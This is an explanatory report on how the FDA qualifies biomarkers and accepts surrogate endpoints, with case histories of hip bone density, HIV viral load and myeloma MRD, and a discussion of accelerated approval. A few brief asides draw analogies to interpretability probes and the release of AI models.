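Suppose a group of companies has found a protein in urine that seems to rise when a drug starts to harm the kidneys. The group begins with a *letter of intent*, which names the biomarker and proposes a context of use, perhaps monitoring healthy volunteers in early trials. The group must also explain why the test is needed. According to CenterWatch's *FDA Lays Out Qualification Path for Biomarkers in Clinical Trials*, the FDA asks applicants in its draft guidance to describe the limits of existing biomarkers and what the new one would add. Applicants can ask for a meeting before they write the letter. Pharma Now's *FDA Revises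 Biomarker Qualification Program Letter of Intent Process* explains that the meeting is meant to expose gaps in the evidence before the applicant spends heavily.

If the FDA accepts the letter, the group writes a *qualification plan* for studying and validating the protein. The 2016 act introduced this step. Citeline's *What's The Plan?* reports that the FDA saw an agreed plan as a key improvement that should eventually speed up the work.

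The group then carries out the plan and submits a *full qualification package* with the results. The package must cover the analytical validation of the urine test and the clinical validation of the protein. The FDA decides whether to qualify the biomarker for the proposed context.

An applicant can fail at any stage, including the last. The FDA runs a sister program, with the same three stages, for clinical outcome assessments, which are mostly questionnaires about patients' symptoms and daily lives. Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025), in *Has FDA’s Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?*, describe an assessment that met every earlier milestone but that the FDA turned down at final review, for reasons they could not determine.

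Applicants for qualification pay no fee and face no deadline between stages. Companies pay fees when they apply to sell a drug, and these help fund the reviews of drug applications. Qualification reviews have no dedicated funding of this kind, so they compete for the time of staff who also assess drug applications. The FDA has acknowledged that limited resources and competing priorities affect how long qualification reviews take.

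### How long each step takes

*Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) measured the program's progress using the FDA's public database. The team works for Friends of Cancer Research, a Washington group that campaigns for faster drug development. On 1 July 2025 the database listed 99 projects, of which the FDA had accepted 61. Of those 61, 30 had reached only the letter of intent, 18 had reached the qualification plan, and eight had ended in qualification. The other five were transferring from the procedure the FDA used before the 2016 act.

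All eight qualified biomarkers had gone through that older procedure, and the most recent was qualified in 2018. Four of the eight were safety biomarkers. Only five of the 61 accepted projects were for surrogate endpoints. Four of those had submitted a plan, and the FDA had accepted three, but none of the five projects had led to a qualified biomarker.

The team also calculated how long the steps took, wherever the database gave dates:

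| Step | Who does the work | FDA target | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the letter of intent | FDA | 3 months | 6 months (43 projects) |
| Prepare the qualification plan | Applicant | None | 32 months (16 projects); 47 for surrogates (4 projects) |
| Review the plan | FDA | 6 or 7 months | 14 months (13 projects) |
| Carry out the plan and assemble the full package | Applicant | None | Unknown |
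| Review the full package | FDA | 10 months | Unknown |

(The target for reviewing a plan is uncertain because Collins and colleagues imply seven months, while Yang and colleagues give six.)

Some of these groups are very small. The 47-month figure for surrogates comes from four projects, so one unusually fast or slow project could shift it a lot. It is plausible that surrogates take longer, though, because they need more evidence than most other biomarkers.

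Reviews of letters of intent have slowed. The FDA finalised its guidance on the process, including the targets, in November 2020. The median review took 5.1 months for the 31 letters sent before then and 13.4 months for the 12 sent afterwards. Plans submitted after the guidance took a median of 11.9 months to review.

Adding up the steps shows roughly how long the whole process takes. Excluding surrogates, the median time to prepare a plan was 31 months. Adding six months for the letter and 14 for the review of the plan brings the total to 51 months. If the FDA then met its ten-month target for the final review, the whole process would take 61 months, or about five years. With the 47-month figure for surrogates, it would take 77 months, or almost six and a half years.

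However, the median total time is not always the sum of the median times for each step. Suppose three projects spend 1, 5 and 6 months on one step, and 6, 1 and 5 months on the next. The median for each step is 5 months, and these add up to 10. The projects take 7, 6 and 11 months in total, so the median total is 7.

There are stronger reasons to think that both sums are too low. They leave out the time between the FDA's acceptance of a plan and the final submission, which could easily take years because the applicant has to do whatever studies remain. The medians also cover only projects that completed the step, so the median time to prepare a plan excludes the 30 projects still at the letter stage, however long their applicants had been working on one. When the FDA rejected a submission and the applicant tried again, Collins and colleagues used the dates of the last attempt, so the review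 times leave out the time spent on failed attempts.

The few complete histories support a longer estimate, at least for surrogates. Bone density spent nine years in the program, according to IFP. ASBMR (2024), the bone research society behind the application, announced in March 2024 that the FDA would finish its final review within ten months, but the ruling came almost 21 months after the announcement. In a related program for questionnaires and similar assessments, Yang and colleagues found that the FDA had qualified 7 of 86 by October 2024, after an average of six years each. Five final reviews with known dates averaged 12.5 months, and the slowest took almost 24.

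The FDA qualified three more biomarkers in the second half of 2025, including bone density and a marker of liver injury. At the start of 2026, the FDA (2026) counted eleven qualified biomarkers and another 63 in development. For 53 of those in development, the letter of intent was the latest submission the FDA had accepted. Singh Deo (2026) reports in *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* that the total number qualified was still eleven on 31 July 2026.

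### Agreeing a surrogate for one drug

On the informal route, a company discusses the surrogate with the FDA as part of developing a particular drug. The FDA offers a special type of meeting for surrogates that are new to a given use, and urges companies to request one early. The staff who handle that disease consider the evidence, without a fixed test, and say whether the surrogate could support an application. Citeline's *‘No Simple Formula’* describes a meeting at which Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, went through the kinds of evidence his staff weigh. Other speakers complained that the FDA was not open enough about its reasoning.

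Getting the FDA to accept an endpoint for a single trial can be quicker than qualification. In a statement carried by Reuters, *FDA Qualifies Total Hip BMD as Regulatory Endpoint* (2025), the osteoporosis drug developer Entera Bio says the FDA agreed in July 2025 to let it use hip bone density as the main measure in a single late-stage trial. The FDA qualified the same measurement for general use five months later. Entera may well have benefited from evidence the qualification project had already gathered, so its case doesn't show that a company working alone could have moved as fast.

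The informal route has its own risk, because the FDA makes its final judgment of the surrogate only when it decides on the drug, after the company has already paid for its trials. Fattorini's *The slow march of clinical biomarkers to become surrogate endpoints* mentions that the FDA, in a rejection letter to one company, objected to the company's surrogate, a measurement in spinal fluid.

### The FDA's list of surrogates

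The 2016 act also required the FDA to publish a list of the surrogates that had been the basis of drug approvals. FDA staff had tried to compile such a list before, but they lacked agreed definitions and their records were scattered. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) describes how they eventually compiled it from old meeting minutes, drug labels, guidance documents and what staff in each division could remember. The FDA published the first version in July 2018 and has to update it every six months.

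Each row of the table lists a disease, a group of patients, a surrogate, the type of approval the surrogate can support, and how the drug works. The row for gout lists the level of uric acid in the blood as the surrogate, along with three kinds of drug. A few rows, including the one for blood pressure in people with hypertension, apply to drugs of any kind. The table covers more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group, and includes some surrogates that the FDA has not yet used to approve a drug.

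A company can't assume that the FDA will accept a surrogate just because it appears in the table. The FDA says it decides case by case, based partly on the drug's mechanism and what other treatments exist. Torcetrapib is an example of why the mechanism matters.

The FDA also approves drugs on surrogates that are not in the table. Its breakthrough designation is for promising treatments of serious conditions. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* counted 61 uses for which drugs with this designation had won ordinary approval on surrogates alone. The table listed the surrogate for that use in 39 cases, only for some other use in 12, and not at all in 10.

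### The evidence behind listed surrogates

The table does not show how strong the evidence for each surrogate is. Joshua Wallach, an epidemiologist at Emory University, led a team that examined this evidence for chronic diseases other than cancer. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) searched for published analyses that pooled clinical trials to measure trial-level surrogacy for 37 surrogates from the table, and found none for 22 of them.

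For the other 15 surrogates, the team found 54 analyses covering 109 pairings of a surrogate with an outcome. Analysts had reported a correlation for 59 of these pairings, and 10 of those had at least one strong correlation, which the team defined as 0.85 or higher (an R-squared of about 0.72).

A surrogate may still be good when the analysis is missing. Some surrogates may hardly need one. For example, the table lists blood potassium as the measure for drugs that treat dangerously high potassium, and few doctors would ask for a pooled analysis before accepting that. The FDA can also draw on trial data that companies have never published. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* notes that FDA officials once said ordinary approvals on a surrogate usually rested, at a minimum, on pooled trials. More recently, they have described a wider mix of evidence, including biological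 mechanism and population studies. Since the table doesn't give the evidence, outsiders can't tell how strong the unpublished support for each surrogate is.

Some of the FDA's own analyses of surrogate endpoints for cancer drugs are public. In *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology*, Walia, Haslam and Prasad (2022) found 15 that FDA staff had published since 2014. Only one showed a strong correlation between a surrogate and how long patients lived. It covered eight trials in newly diagnosed acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and the surrogate was the time until the treatment failed, the cancer returned or the patient died. Thirteen of the 15 analyses used only trials that companies had submitted to the FDA. Walia and colleagues think this could exaggerate how well a surrogate works.

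Across several analyses, progression-free survival (how long patients live without their cancer getting worse) correlated strongly with overall survival in some settings and weakly in others. The trial-level correlation was 0.83 for immune therapies in advanced lung cancer and 0.27 for a mix of drugs in advanced melanoma. With only 13 trials in each analysis, chance could explain part of the gap. But if much of it is real, it's a good reason for the FDA to tie acceptance of a surrogate to a context of use.

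The FDA has often accepted surrogates without that kind of match. In *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*, Chen, Haslam and Prasad (2020) counted about 194 uses of surrogates to approve cancer drugs since 1992. In about a third of them, the FDA was relying on the surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer, often with little or no evidence that it predicted survival there.

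### What each route gains and loses

The main advantage of qualification is that everyone can use the result, but this also makes companies reluctant to pay for it, because the evidence they fund also benefits their competitors. Applicants may also wait years and end up with a context of use too narrow for the trial they wanted to run.

Companies on the informal route can keep their data private and gather evidence on the drug's development schedule, but they often don't share what they learn. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) points out that when a drug fails or a company abandons it, nobody systematically collects the evidence about its biomarkers. Another company may then repeat the studies without knowing how they turned out.

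AI developers may face a similar problem, though this is an inference from the drug system. A developer might find that a probe raises false alarms on a model it then decides not to release. If the developer doesn't publish the result, others could keep trusting similar probes.

Qualification can also be less useful than it sounds. Companies told Friends of Cancer Research that they weren't sure FDA reviewers would rely on a qualified biomarker without asking for more evidence. The record of questionnaires suggests this worry is reasonable. Yang and colleagues found that only three of the seven qualified questionnaires had contributed to the FDA's assessment of a drug, and none had been the main measure in a trial. The FDA had qualified all seven for exploratory use only.

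One of the three was EXACT, a diary in which people with chronic lung disease record flare-ups. Five years after the FDA qualified it, a company wanted to use it as a secondary measure in its application, and the FDA replied that an exploratory role was more appropriate. Companies can also use a measure long before the FDA formally qualifies it. They had used the KCCQ, a heart failure questionnaire, in drug applications since 2003, but the FDA did not qualify it until 2020. Questionnaires aren't surrogates, so these cases are only indirect evidence about biomarkers, but the FDA runs its qualification programs for both under the same law.

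### Proposals for reform

The simplest proposal is to give the program more money. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* reports experts' complaints that the program lacks dedicated staff and expertise. Friends of Cancer Research suggests that the FDA could charge fees, as it does for drug applications, and publish how often it meets its targets.

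If the FDA met its targets of reviewing letters in three months and plans in six, the 61-month estimate would fall only to 50 months and the 77-month estimate only to 66. Most of the remaining time would be the applicant's own work. Clearer advice from the FDA might shorten that work, but it can't replace missing evidence. Speakers at a 2026 conference identified evidence as the main constraint, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Meeting Recap Endpoints Meeting 2026* (2026). Richard Pazdur, who used to run the FDA's cancer centre, warned there against making speed the goal, because the review process makes decisions trustworthy.

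A working group convened by Friends of Cancer Research made a more ambitious proposal, to replace the single yes-or-no decision with four tiers. Ten of the group's 19 members worked for drug companies.

| Tier | Evidence required | What developers could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool validation | The test measures the biomarker reliably | Collect data in trials |
| 2. Exploratory recognition | Early clinical evidence and a plausible biological link | Explore hypotheses and guide further work |
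| 3. Development qualification | The biomarker is associated with the outcome | Use it in many programs for lower-risk purposes, or as a reasonably likely surrogate in a specific program |
| 4. Full qualification | Strong and consistent evidence for a defined context | Use it in any program in that context, including as a surrogate |

An applicant could enter at whichever tier its evidence supported. If the FDA had already relied on a surrogate to approve one company's drug, that experience would count towards tier 3. Congress would have to change the law first, because the 2016 act defines qualification as one decision about a complete package.

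Supporters argue that this fits how people develop biomarkers. In Pink Sheet's *Tiered Risk Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility*, Rasika Kalamegham of Genentech says that the program's designers imagined one organisation doing everything, whereas the firms that build tests are usually not the experts who study patients. Under the proposal, a firm could get recognition for an accurate test and leave the clinical question to others. The same split could suit interpretability, since researchers might show that a probe gives repeatable readings well before anyone knows whether they predict harm. This is again an inference, because the working group considered only drugs.

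Michael Montalto of Amgen compares the tiers to accelerated approval. The comparison is incomplete because the FDA can withdraw an accelerated approval if the confirmatory trial fails. The working group, by contrast, would let a biomarker stay at its tier where appropriate and describes no deadline for producing stronger evidence.

People may treat a low tier as an endorsement. According to the Federation of American Scientists, drug developers already regard the surrogates in the FDA's table as accepted, whatever the evidence behind them. The Federation wants the FDA to add a summary of the evidence for each surrogate, and Wallach recommends the same in Jordan (2024), *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers*. The Federation also wants independent experts to re-examine the surrogates every year, and the FDA to retire those that fail to predict outcomes.

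For the informal route, Duke-Margolis suggests that the FDA publish worked examples of how it judged surrogates for particular drugs, including cases where later trials did not confirm the benefit. Regulators it consulted cautioned that decisions may look inconsistent from outside because of real differences between diseases, drugs or the evidence companies submitted. Published examples would let outsiders check this.

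Studies that test doubtful surrogates would still need funding. A company whose drug is already on sale because of a surrogate has little to gain from a study that might discredit the surrogate, so the Federation proposes that the National Institutes of Health and other public agencies fund this work.

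## How bone density, HIV viral load and residual myeloma cells came to be accepted

The FDA accepted HIV viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood, within a few years of the first practical tests for it. Bone density took about four decades. Minimal residual disease, the cancer cells that remain after treatment for multiple myeloma, is only partly accepted after about two decades. An FDA advisory committee has backed it for accelerated approval but not for ordinary approval.

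Nobody formally registers the first proposal of a surrogate, so the earliest dates in this table are approximate.

| | Bone density | HIV viral load | Minimal residual disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious proposal | 1980s | Mid-1990s | Early 2000s |
| Trials with outcome data | 1990s | Late 1980s | Late 2000s |
| Pooled analysis | Early 2000s (published results), 2020 (patient records) | 1997 | 2016–17 (published results), 2024 (patient records) |
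| Acceptance | December 2025 | Committee support in 1997, final guidance in 2002 | Committee vote in April 2024 |
| Type of approval | Ordinary | Ordinary | Accelerated only |

### The fluoride trial

Researchers used bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials before the 1990s. Thin bones break more easily, so a drug that made them denser seemed likely to prevent fractures.

In a four-year trial published in 1990, investigators randomly assigned 202 women with osteoporosis and spinal fractures to take sodium fluoride or a placebo. Compared with the placebo group, the fluoride group's bone density rose by 35% in the spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. But the fluoride group had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, a difference that could be due to chance. The fluoride group also had 72 fractures elsewhere in the body, compared with 24 in the placebo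 group.

IFP explains that fluoride changes the chemistry of bone mineral, making bone denser but more brittle. A review by Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues (2000), *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis*, also concluded that fluoride raises spinal bone density without preventing spinal fractures. It found that higher doses increased the risk of other fractures.

Scanning the hip instead of the spine would probably not have exposed the problem with fluoride. Researchers later calculated that a gain of about 3% in hip density should predict fewer hip fractures, and fluoride produced gains of 10% to 12% in the parts of the hip that the investigators measured. Testing whether the denser bone is also stronger gives better protection. According to IFP, developers must now show a consistent link between density and strength in animals before they test a drug in people, and fluoride would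 fail at that stage.

A 1991 trial of another drug, etidronate, added to the doubts. Fractures seemed to increase in one group of patients during the third year, although etidronate reduced fractures overall. The investigators warned that several of the fractures came from accidents and that the increase was probably due to chance. IFP thinks people would have dismissed the result if fluoride hadn't already made them suspicious.

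From the mid-1990s, companies had to run large fracture trials to get osteoporosis drugs approved. These trials were expensive, but almost all of them also measured bone density, which gave researchers the evidence they needed to test it properly as a surrogate for fractures.

### Five years of collecting data

In the early 2000s, two teams pooled published trial results, one from 12 trials and the other from 18. FNIH's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update* (2016), a progress report to the FDA that includes data up to August 2018, describes these analyses as early evidence that changes in bone density could predict fewer fractures. But the analyses covered only drugs that slow the breakdown of bone. Published results are also hard to combine, because trials measure density at different times and define fractures differently.

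In 2008 Mary Bouxsein, a bone researcher at Harvard, argued for a surrogate endpoint because fairly effective drugs already existed, so a trial would have to be huge to show that a new one was better. In 2013 she and several colleagues began the project that became SABRE, the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a charity that supports the US medical research agency, backed it.

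The team wanted individual patients' records so it could measure bone density and count fractures the same way across trials. Those records belonged to many companies and research groups. Some had changed hands when companies merged or sold a drug, and the team had to work out who owned them. Each owner had its own legal requirements, and companies couldn't share results from trials that were still running. The records also arrived in different formats, which the team had to convert into a single format.

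SABRE had only about $2 million for more than a decade of work. Most of the money came from drug companies, and some came from small grants, including one from the National Dairy Council. The leaders were academics who also taught, did other research and saw patients. One of them, Dennis Black, told IFP that more staff to handle the data would have sped up the work.

By August 2018 the team had identified 55 trials with 155,189 participants, though a few datasets had yet to arrive. The trials covered several kinds of drug, including some that companies had never submitted for approval. The team later added trials of romosozumab, a newer drug that builds bone and slows its breakdown. The final collection contained 52 trials from about 15 companies, with about 160,000 participants, according to ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025).

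### How well bone density predicted fractures

The main analysis, *Treatment-related changes in bone mineral density as a surrogate biomarker* (Black, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), used fewer than half of these trials. It covered 23 placebo-controlled trials with 91,779 participants and compared each drug's effect on bone density over 24 months with its effect on fractures.

The table gives the trial-level R-squared for total hip density, with 95% confidence intervals from SABRE's later analyses. The first two columns of figures use density changes after 24 and 12 months.

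| Fractures | 24 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Spine | 0.73 (0.33 to 0.84) | 0.59 (0.19 to 0.75) |
| Outside the spine | 0.53 (0.11 to 0.72) | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.52) |
| Hip | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.65) | 0.27 (0.00 to 0.54) |

The result for the spine just passes the cutoff that Joshua Wallach's team used for a strong surrogate, an R-squared of about 0.72. The result for the hip is much weaker, and the interval is so wide that the true relationship could be anywhere from negligible to fairly strong. One reason is that hip fractures are rare. FNIH counted about 1,600 in the whole collection, compared with about 5,200 spinal fractures. Hip fractures are also among the most dangerous, and IFP reports that about a quarter of patients die within a year of one.

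The intervals are also wide because few trials were usable. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) included only 14 trials, with 70,447 participants, in its 24-month analysis of spinal fractures. The other trials lacked 24-month hip density measurements or data on the relevant fractures, or were unsuitable for another reason.

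Supporters of bone density compare it with blood pressure, which regulators accepted long ago. IFP gives an R-squared of 0.58 for diastolic blood pressure and stroke, while Entera Bio (2025), a company developing an osteoporosis drug, gives 0.37 for blood pressure and stroke. Bone density has a higher R-squared than either of these for spinal fractures. For hip fractures, its R-squared is slightly above Entera Bio's figure and clearly below IFP's.

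Black and colleagues also calculated how much a drug would have to raise hip density to make a benefit almost certain. The threshold was 1.42% for the type of fracture that was easiest to predict and 3.18% for hip fractures, the hardest. IFP notes that only drugs with proven benefits in large trials, such as denosumab and zoledronic acid, exceeded the hip-fracture threshold. Changes in hip density accounted for 44% to 67% of the drugs' effect on fractures, so much of the benefit may have come through effects the scans didn't measure.

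It is less clear how well these results apply to new kinds of drug. Most of the trials tested drugs that slow the breakdown of bone, but future drugs are more likely to build new bone. Vilaca and colleagues ran the 24-month analysis with every eligible drug, then again without the two that worked differently, and got similar results. That is only weak reassurance, because 12 of the 14 spinal fracture trials were in both analyses. However, the two excluded drugs fell on the line, and a 12-month analysis that included five trials of drugs that worked differently was also broadly consistent.

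The team also needed to show that a small trial would give the right result. Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, repeatedly drew small groups of patients from large completed trials and compared their density results with the full trials' fracture results. When the groups had more than 500 patients, the two agreed at least 90% of the time for 9 of the 11 trials that recorded spinal fractures. This helps show how many patients a trial needs, but it can't show that a drug with a new mechanism would behave like the drugs in those trials.

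### From the letter of intent to qualification

IFP dates SABRE's letter of intent to 2018, but FNIH's progress report refers to an original letter in 2016. *Planning for biomarker qualification, implementation and dissemination for BMD*, a federal grant record in NIH RePORTER, also dates the start of work with the FDA to 2016. Both dates for the letter may be right, since the law changed in December 2016 and older projects had to move to the new procedure.

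The FDA accepted the qualification plan in 2022. The team submitted its full package in August 2023 according to the grant record, or in November according to Entera Bio. In March 2024 the FDA agreed to finish its review by January 2025. Medical societies and patient groups wrote to the FDA in support, as in AOA's *Support for the SABRE Project's Request to Qualify Bone Mineral Density* (2024). The FDA missed that deadline and qualified bone density on 19 December 2025.

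The twelve years divide roughly like this:

| Work | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the data | 2013 to 2018 | About 5 years |
| Completing the analysis, agreeing a plan with the FDA and preparing the package | 2018 to August 2023 | About 5 years |
| Final submission and review | August 2023 to December 2025 | 2 years and 4 months |

The stages overlapped, because the team was presenting early analyses by 2016 and still adding trials after August 2018. The middle period also includes both the team's own work and time spent waiting for the FDA. But the FDA's missed deadline accounts for only 11 months, and the project would have taken more than 11 years even if the FDA had met it.

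The FDA qualified a measure of bone density for phase 3 trials of experimental treatments in post-menopausal women with osteoporosis at risk of fracture. The measure is the percentage change in total hip bone density from baseline to 24 months, taken by dual-energy X-ray scan.

This is broader in some ways than SABRE's proposal in the progress report. SABRE had suggested a minimum gain in density, for example 3%. It also wanted animal evidence that bone quality was normal or better, and evidence from a human trial that the drug reduced spinal fractures. It expected companies to get accelerated approval first and confirm the benefit later. The FDA's announcement includes none of these conditions and calls bone density a validated surrogate. *Osteoporosis Drug Development Boosted By New Bone Mineral Density Surrogate Endpoint* (Sutter, 2026) reports that bone density can support regular approval.

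The FDA can still ask for more evidence when it reviews a particular drug. According to a later statement from Entera Bio (2025), the FDA's review treats the density thresholds as reference points for planning trials rather than strict pass marks. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, cautions that a drug with a new mechanism may need additional evidence. He also points out that SABRE compared groups of patients, so its results don't show that a woman whose density improves will avoid a fracture.

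Entera Bio is developing a tablet form of teriparatide. In July 2025, before the qualification, the FDA agreed to let the company use hip density. Entera planned a 24-month trial that would also count spinal fractures as a secondary measure. Teriparatide was a relatively easy case because doctors have prescribed it as an injection since 2002.

Entera Bio (2026) announced in June that the FDA had accepted a plan to measure hip density in about 750 women after 12 months, half the period in the qualified context of use. SABRE's own figures show a weaker relationship with fractures at 12 months. The company will compare its tablet with the injection and follow patients for a second year, which may explain why the FDA accepted the shorter period.

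### HIV and the search for a better marker

HIV destroys CD4 cells, white blood cells that help coordinate the immune response, and people become seriously ill when they have too few. In 1986, investigators tested AZT, the first HIV drug, against a placebo in 282 people with AIDS or related symptoms. They stopped the comparison early because 19 people on placebo had died and only one on AZT had.

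That difference was large enough to show a benefit without a surrogate. A benefit was harder to show in later trials, which compared new drugs with AZT or enrolled healthier people who might not fall ill for years. In 1991 the FDA approved another drug, didanosine, based largely on CD4 counts.

CD4 counts proved to be a mediocre surrogate. The Concorde trial, run in Britain, Ireland and France, enrolled 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms. Half took AZT immediately and the rest waited until they became ill or their CD4 counts fell. Those who started immediately had higher CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of them were alive, compared with 94% of those who waited. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming reviewed 16 HIV trials in the 1990s. Treatment improved CD4 counts in seven of the eight trials where it delayed AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where it didn't.

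Viral load had a stronger biological rationale, because HIV drugs work by stopping the virus from copying itself. When practical tests arrived in the mid-1990s, researchers could check them quickly on blood that earlier studies had frozen. In one study of 180 men with samples from the mid-1980s, about 8% of those in the lowest quarter for viral load developed AIDS within five years, compared with 62% of those in the highest quarter.

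This showed that viral load predicted how patients would do, but not that lowering it would help them. To test that, researchers used stored samples from a US Veterans Affairs trial that had compared early and late treatment with AZT. A large fall in viral load accounted for an estimated 59% of the drug's benefit. This was encouraging, but the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 112%.

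More evidence came quickly, because people with advanced HIV were still falling ill and dying at a high rate. In a trial reported in 1997, 1,156 people with low CD4 counts received either two drugs or the same two plus indinavir, which blocks an enzyme the virus needs. Over a typical follow-up of 38 weeks, 11% of those on two drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 6% of those on three. An osteoporosis trial, by contrast, would need several years to count enough fractures.

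In July 1997 an FDA advisory committee considered pooled data from several thousand patients and supported HIV viral load as a basis for ordinary approval. The FDA's final guidance in 2002 let companies seek accelerated approval with 24 weeks of viral load data and ordinary approval with 48 weeks.

The trial-level evidence was imperfect. A pooled analysis of 16 trials, published in 2000, found that two comparisons of drugs could show similar changes in viral load and CD4 counts but different effects on illness. By then, though, doctors had good reason to believe that suppressing the virus saved lives, because US deaths from HIV had fallen by almost half between 1996 and 1997 as combination treatment spread. Leaving patients on a weaker treatment until enough of them became ill to compare the treatments would have been very hard to defend.

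Patients also influenced the process. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP held a large protest at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs. Activists learned the details of trial design and won places on research committees. In 1994, however, the Treatment Action Group, founded by former members of ACT UP, opposed the early approval of saquinavir and asked for a large trial to test whether the drug helped people stay well.

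### Multiple myeloma

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies. Cancer cells that survive treatment are called minimal residual disease (MRD). To look for them, doctors take a sample of bone marrow, and a laboratory tags the cells with fluorescent markers or reads their DNA. A patient is MRD-negative if the laboratory finds no cancer cells, usually with a test that can detect one in 100,000 cells.

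With better drugs, many newly diagnosed myeloma patients now go years before their cancer returns, so a trial that waits for relapses can take most of a decade. A measurable residual disease (MRD) result is available much sooner, often about a year after treatment starts.

Two research groups tested minimal residual disease (MRD) as a surrogate, each pooling records of almost 5,000 patients from roughly ten trials. Patients with no detectable myeloma cells after treatment (MRD-negative) were much less likely to relapse or die. The association between a treatment's effect on MRD and its effect on relapse or survival was weaker and less certain. Many other cancer surrogates also predict individual patients' outcomes better than they predict treatment effects across trials.

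On 12 April 2024 the FDA's cancer drug advisory committee voted 12 to 0 that the evidence supported using MRD for accelerated approval. In an interview with Fattorini, Ann Mongan of Bristol Myers Squibb argued that a unanimous vote may mean the FDA waited too long, because by then there was nothing left to dispute. Her company sells myeloma drugs and would benefit from faster trials, but she has a point about the downside of waiting. However, the committee was unanimous only about provisional use, which members could support while still doubting whether MRD reliably predicts survival.

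Results for the drug venetoclax support such doubts. In a trial of 291 people whose myeloma had returned or stopped responding to treatment, 13% of those who received venetoclax became MRD-negative, compared with 1% on placebo. The venetoclax group also went longer before their cancer got worse. But a higher proportion of them died, which the MRD results alone would not have shown. In the figures the FDA released in 2019, 41 of the 194 patients on venetoclax had died, compared with 11 of the 97 on placebo.

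The committee's vote was advisory. The FDA has not qualified MRD through its biomarker program, so companies still need the agency's agreement to use MRD for each drug.

### Why some surrogates moved faster

HIV and osteoporosis differed most in how long researchers had to wait for outcomes. Trials of people with advanced HIV could produce answers within a year. Fracture trials took several years each, and researchers needed many of them to test bone density as a surrogate. Myeloma trials now take longer to produce outcomes because treatment has improved.

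Access to old data mattered almost as much. HIV researchers could test frozen blood as soon as they had a new assay. SABRE didn't need new trials either, but it spent about five years obtaining existing records. A shared archive would probably have saved more time than the FDA finishing its final review on schedule.

Earlier failures delayed the acceptance of bone density. Regulators had a concrete reason to distrust it after fluoride, and they kept asking for fracture trials for about three decades. CD4 counts failed in a similar way in the Concorde trial, but HIV researchers soon had a better measure to try, viral load. They also faced an epidemic in which delay was clearly leading to deaths. Osteoporosis, by contrast, already had effective treatments. Patient groups supported SABRE, but their 2024 letter didn't secure a decision on time.

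How soon a surrogate is accepted also depends on its intended use. MRD might still not be accepted if the committee had asked whether it could support ordinary approval. SABRE's proposal for bone density included extra safeguards and later confirmation, but the FDA eventually gave the measure a higher grade than that plan required. A provisional role might have been available years earlier.

These comparisons are suggestive at best, because three cases are too few to separate so many causes. All three were also chosen because a regulator or its advisers eventually accepted them, which makes the process look quicker and more successful than it usually is. Bone density was one of five surrogate projects in the FDA's qualification program in July 2025. The other four have no completion time to include in an average, and some may never have one.

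Looking only at successes can also make a condition look like a cause of success when less successful surrogates had it too. Fast outcomes and determined activists were present in HIV research for both CD4 counts and viral load, but CD4 counts predicted the effects of treatment less well. HDL cholesterol had decades of population data and the backing of a large drug company, yet torcetrapib, which raised HDL, increased deaths.

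## Provisional approval on a surrogate and what confirmatory trials found

When the FDA's advisers backed minimal residual disease as an endpoint for accelerated approval, they accepted that myeloma drugs could go on sale before anyone knew whether the drugs helped people live longer. The FDA created this route in 1992, during the HIV epidemic, for patients who could not wait for long trials. Companies now use it mostly for cancer drugs. Of those that researchers have followed for more than five years, fewer than half have been shown to help patients live longer or better.

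### How accelerated approval works

The drug must treat a serious condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company must show convincingly that the drug changes a surrogate endpoint, and the FDA must judge that the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The uncertainty is therefore meant to be about whether the surrogate predicts the benefit, and the rule doesn't set a minimum probability. A company can also use an *intermediate clinical endpoint*, an earlier outcome that may predict the one that matters most.

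If the confirmatory trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one. If the trial doesn't show a benefit, or the company fails to run it, the FDA can withdraw the approval. In the meantime, as *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* points out, the drug formally counts as fully approved. Doctors can prescribe it like any other drug, and patients may not realise that its benefit is still in question.

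Provisional approval lets a regulator act on evidence without being convinced by it, which makes sense only if the regulator can correct its mistakes reasonably quickly. Suppose the FDA approves ten drugs on a surrogate and five of them work. Each of the five saves 100 lives a year, while each of the others kills 20 people a year through side effects. Confirmatory trials take three years.

If the FDA had waited for the trials, it would have approved only the five good drugs, but three years later. Approving all ten early therefore saves 1,500 lives, before counting deaths from the bad drugs. Those drugs will have killed 300 people if the FDA removes them as soon as the trials end, but 1,500 if it takes 15 years to remove them, cancelling the gain. A provisional standard for releasing AI models would presumably also depend on prompt withdrawal.

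### What happened to the cancer drugs

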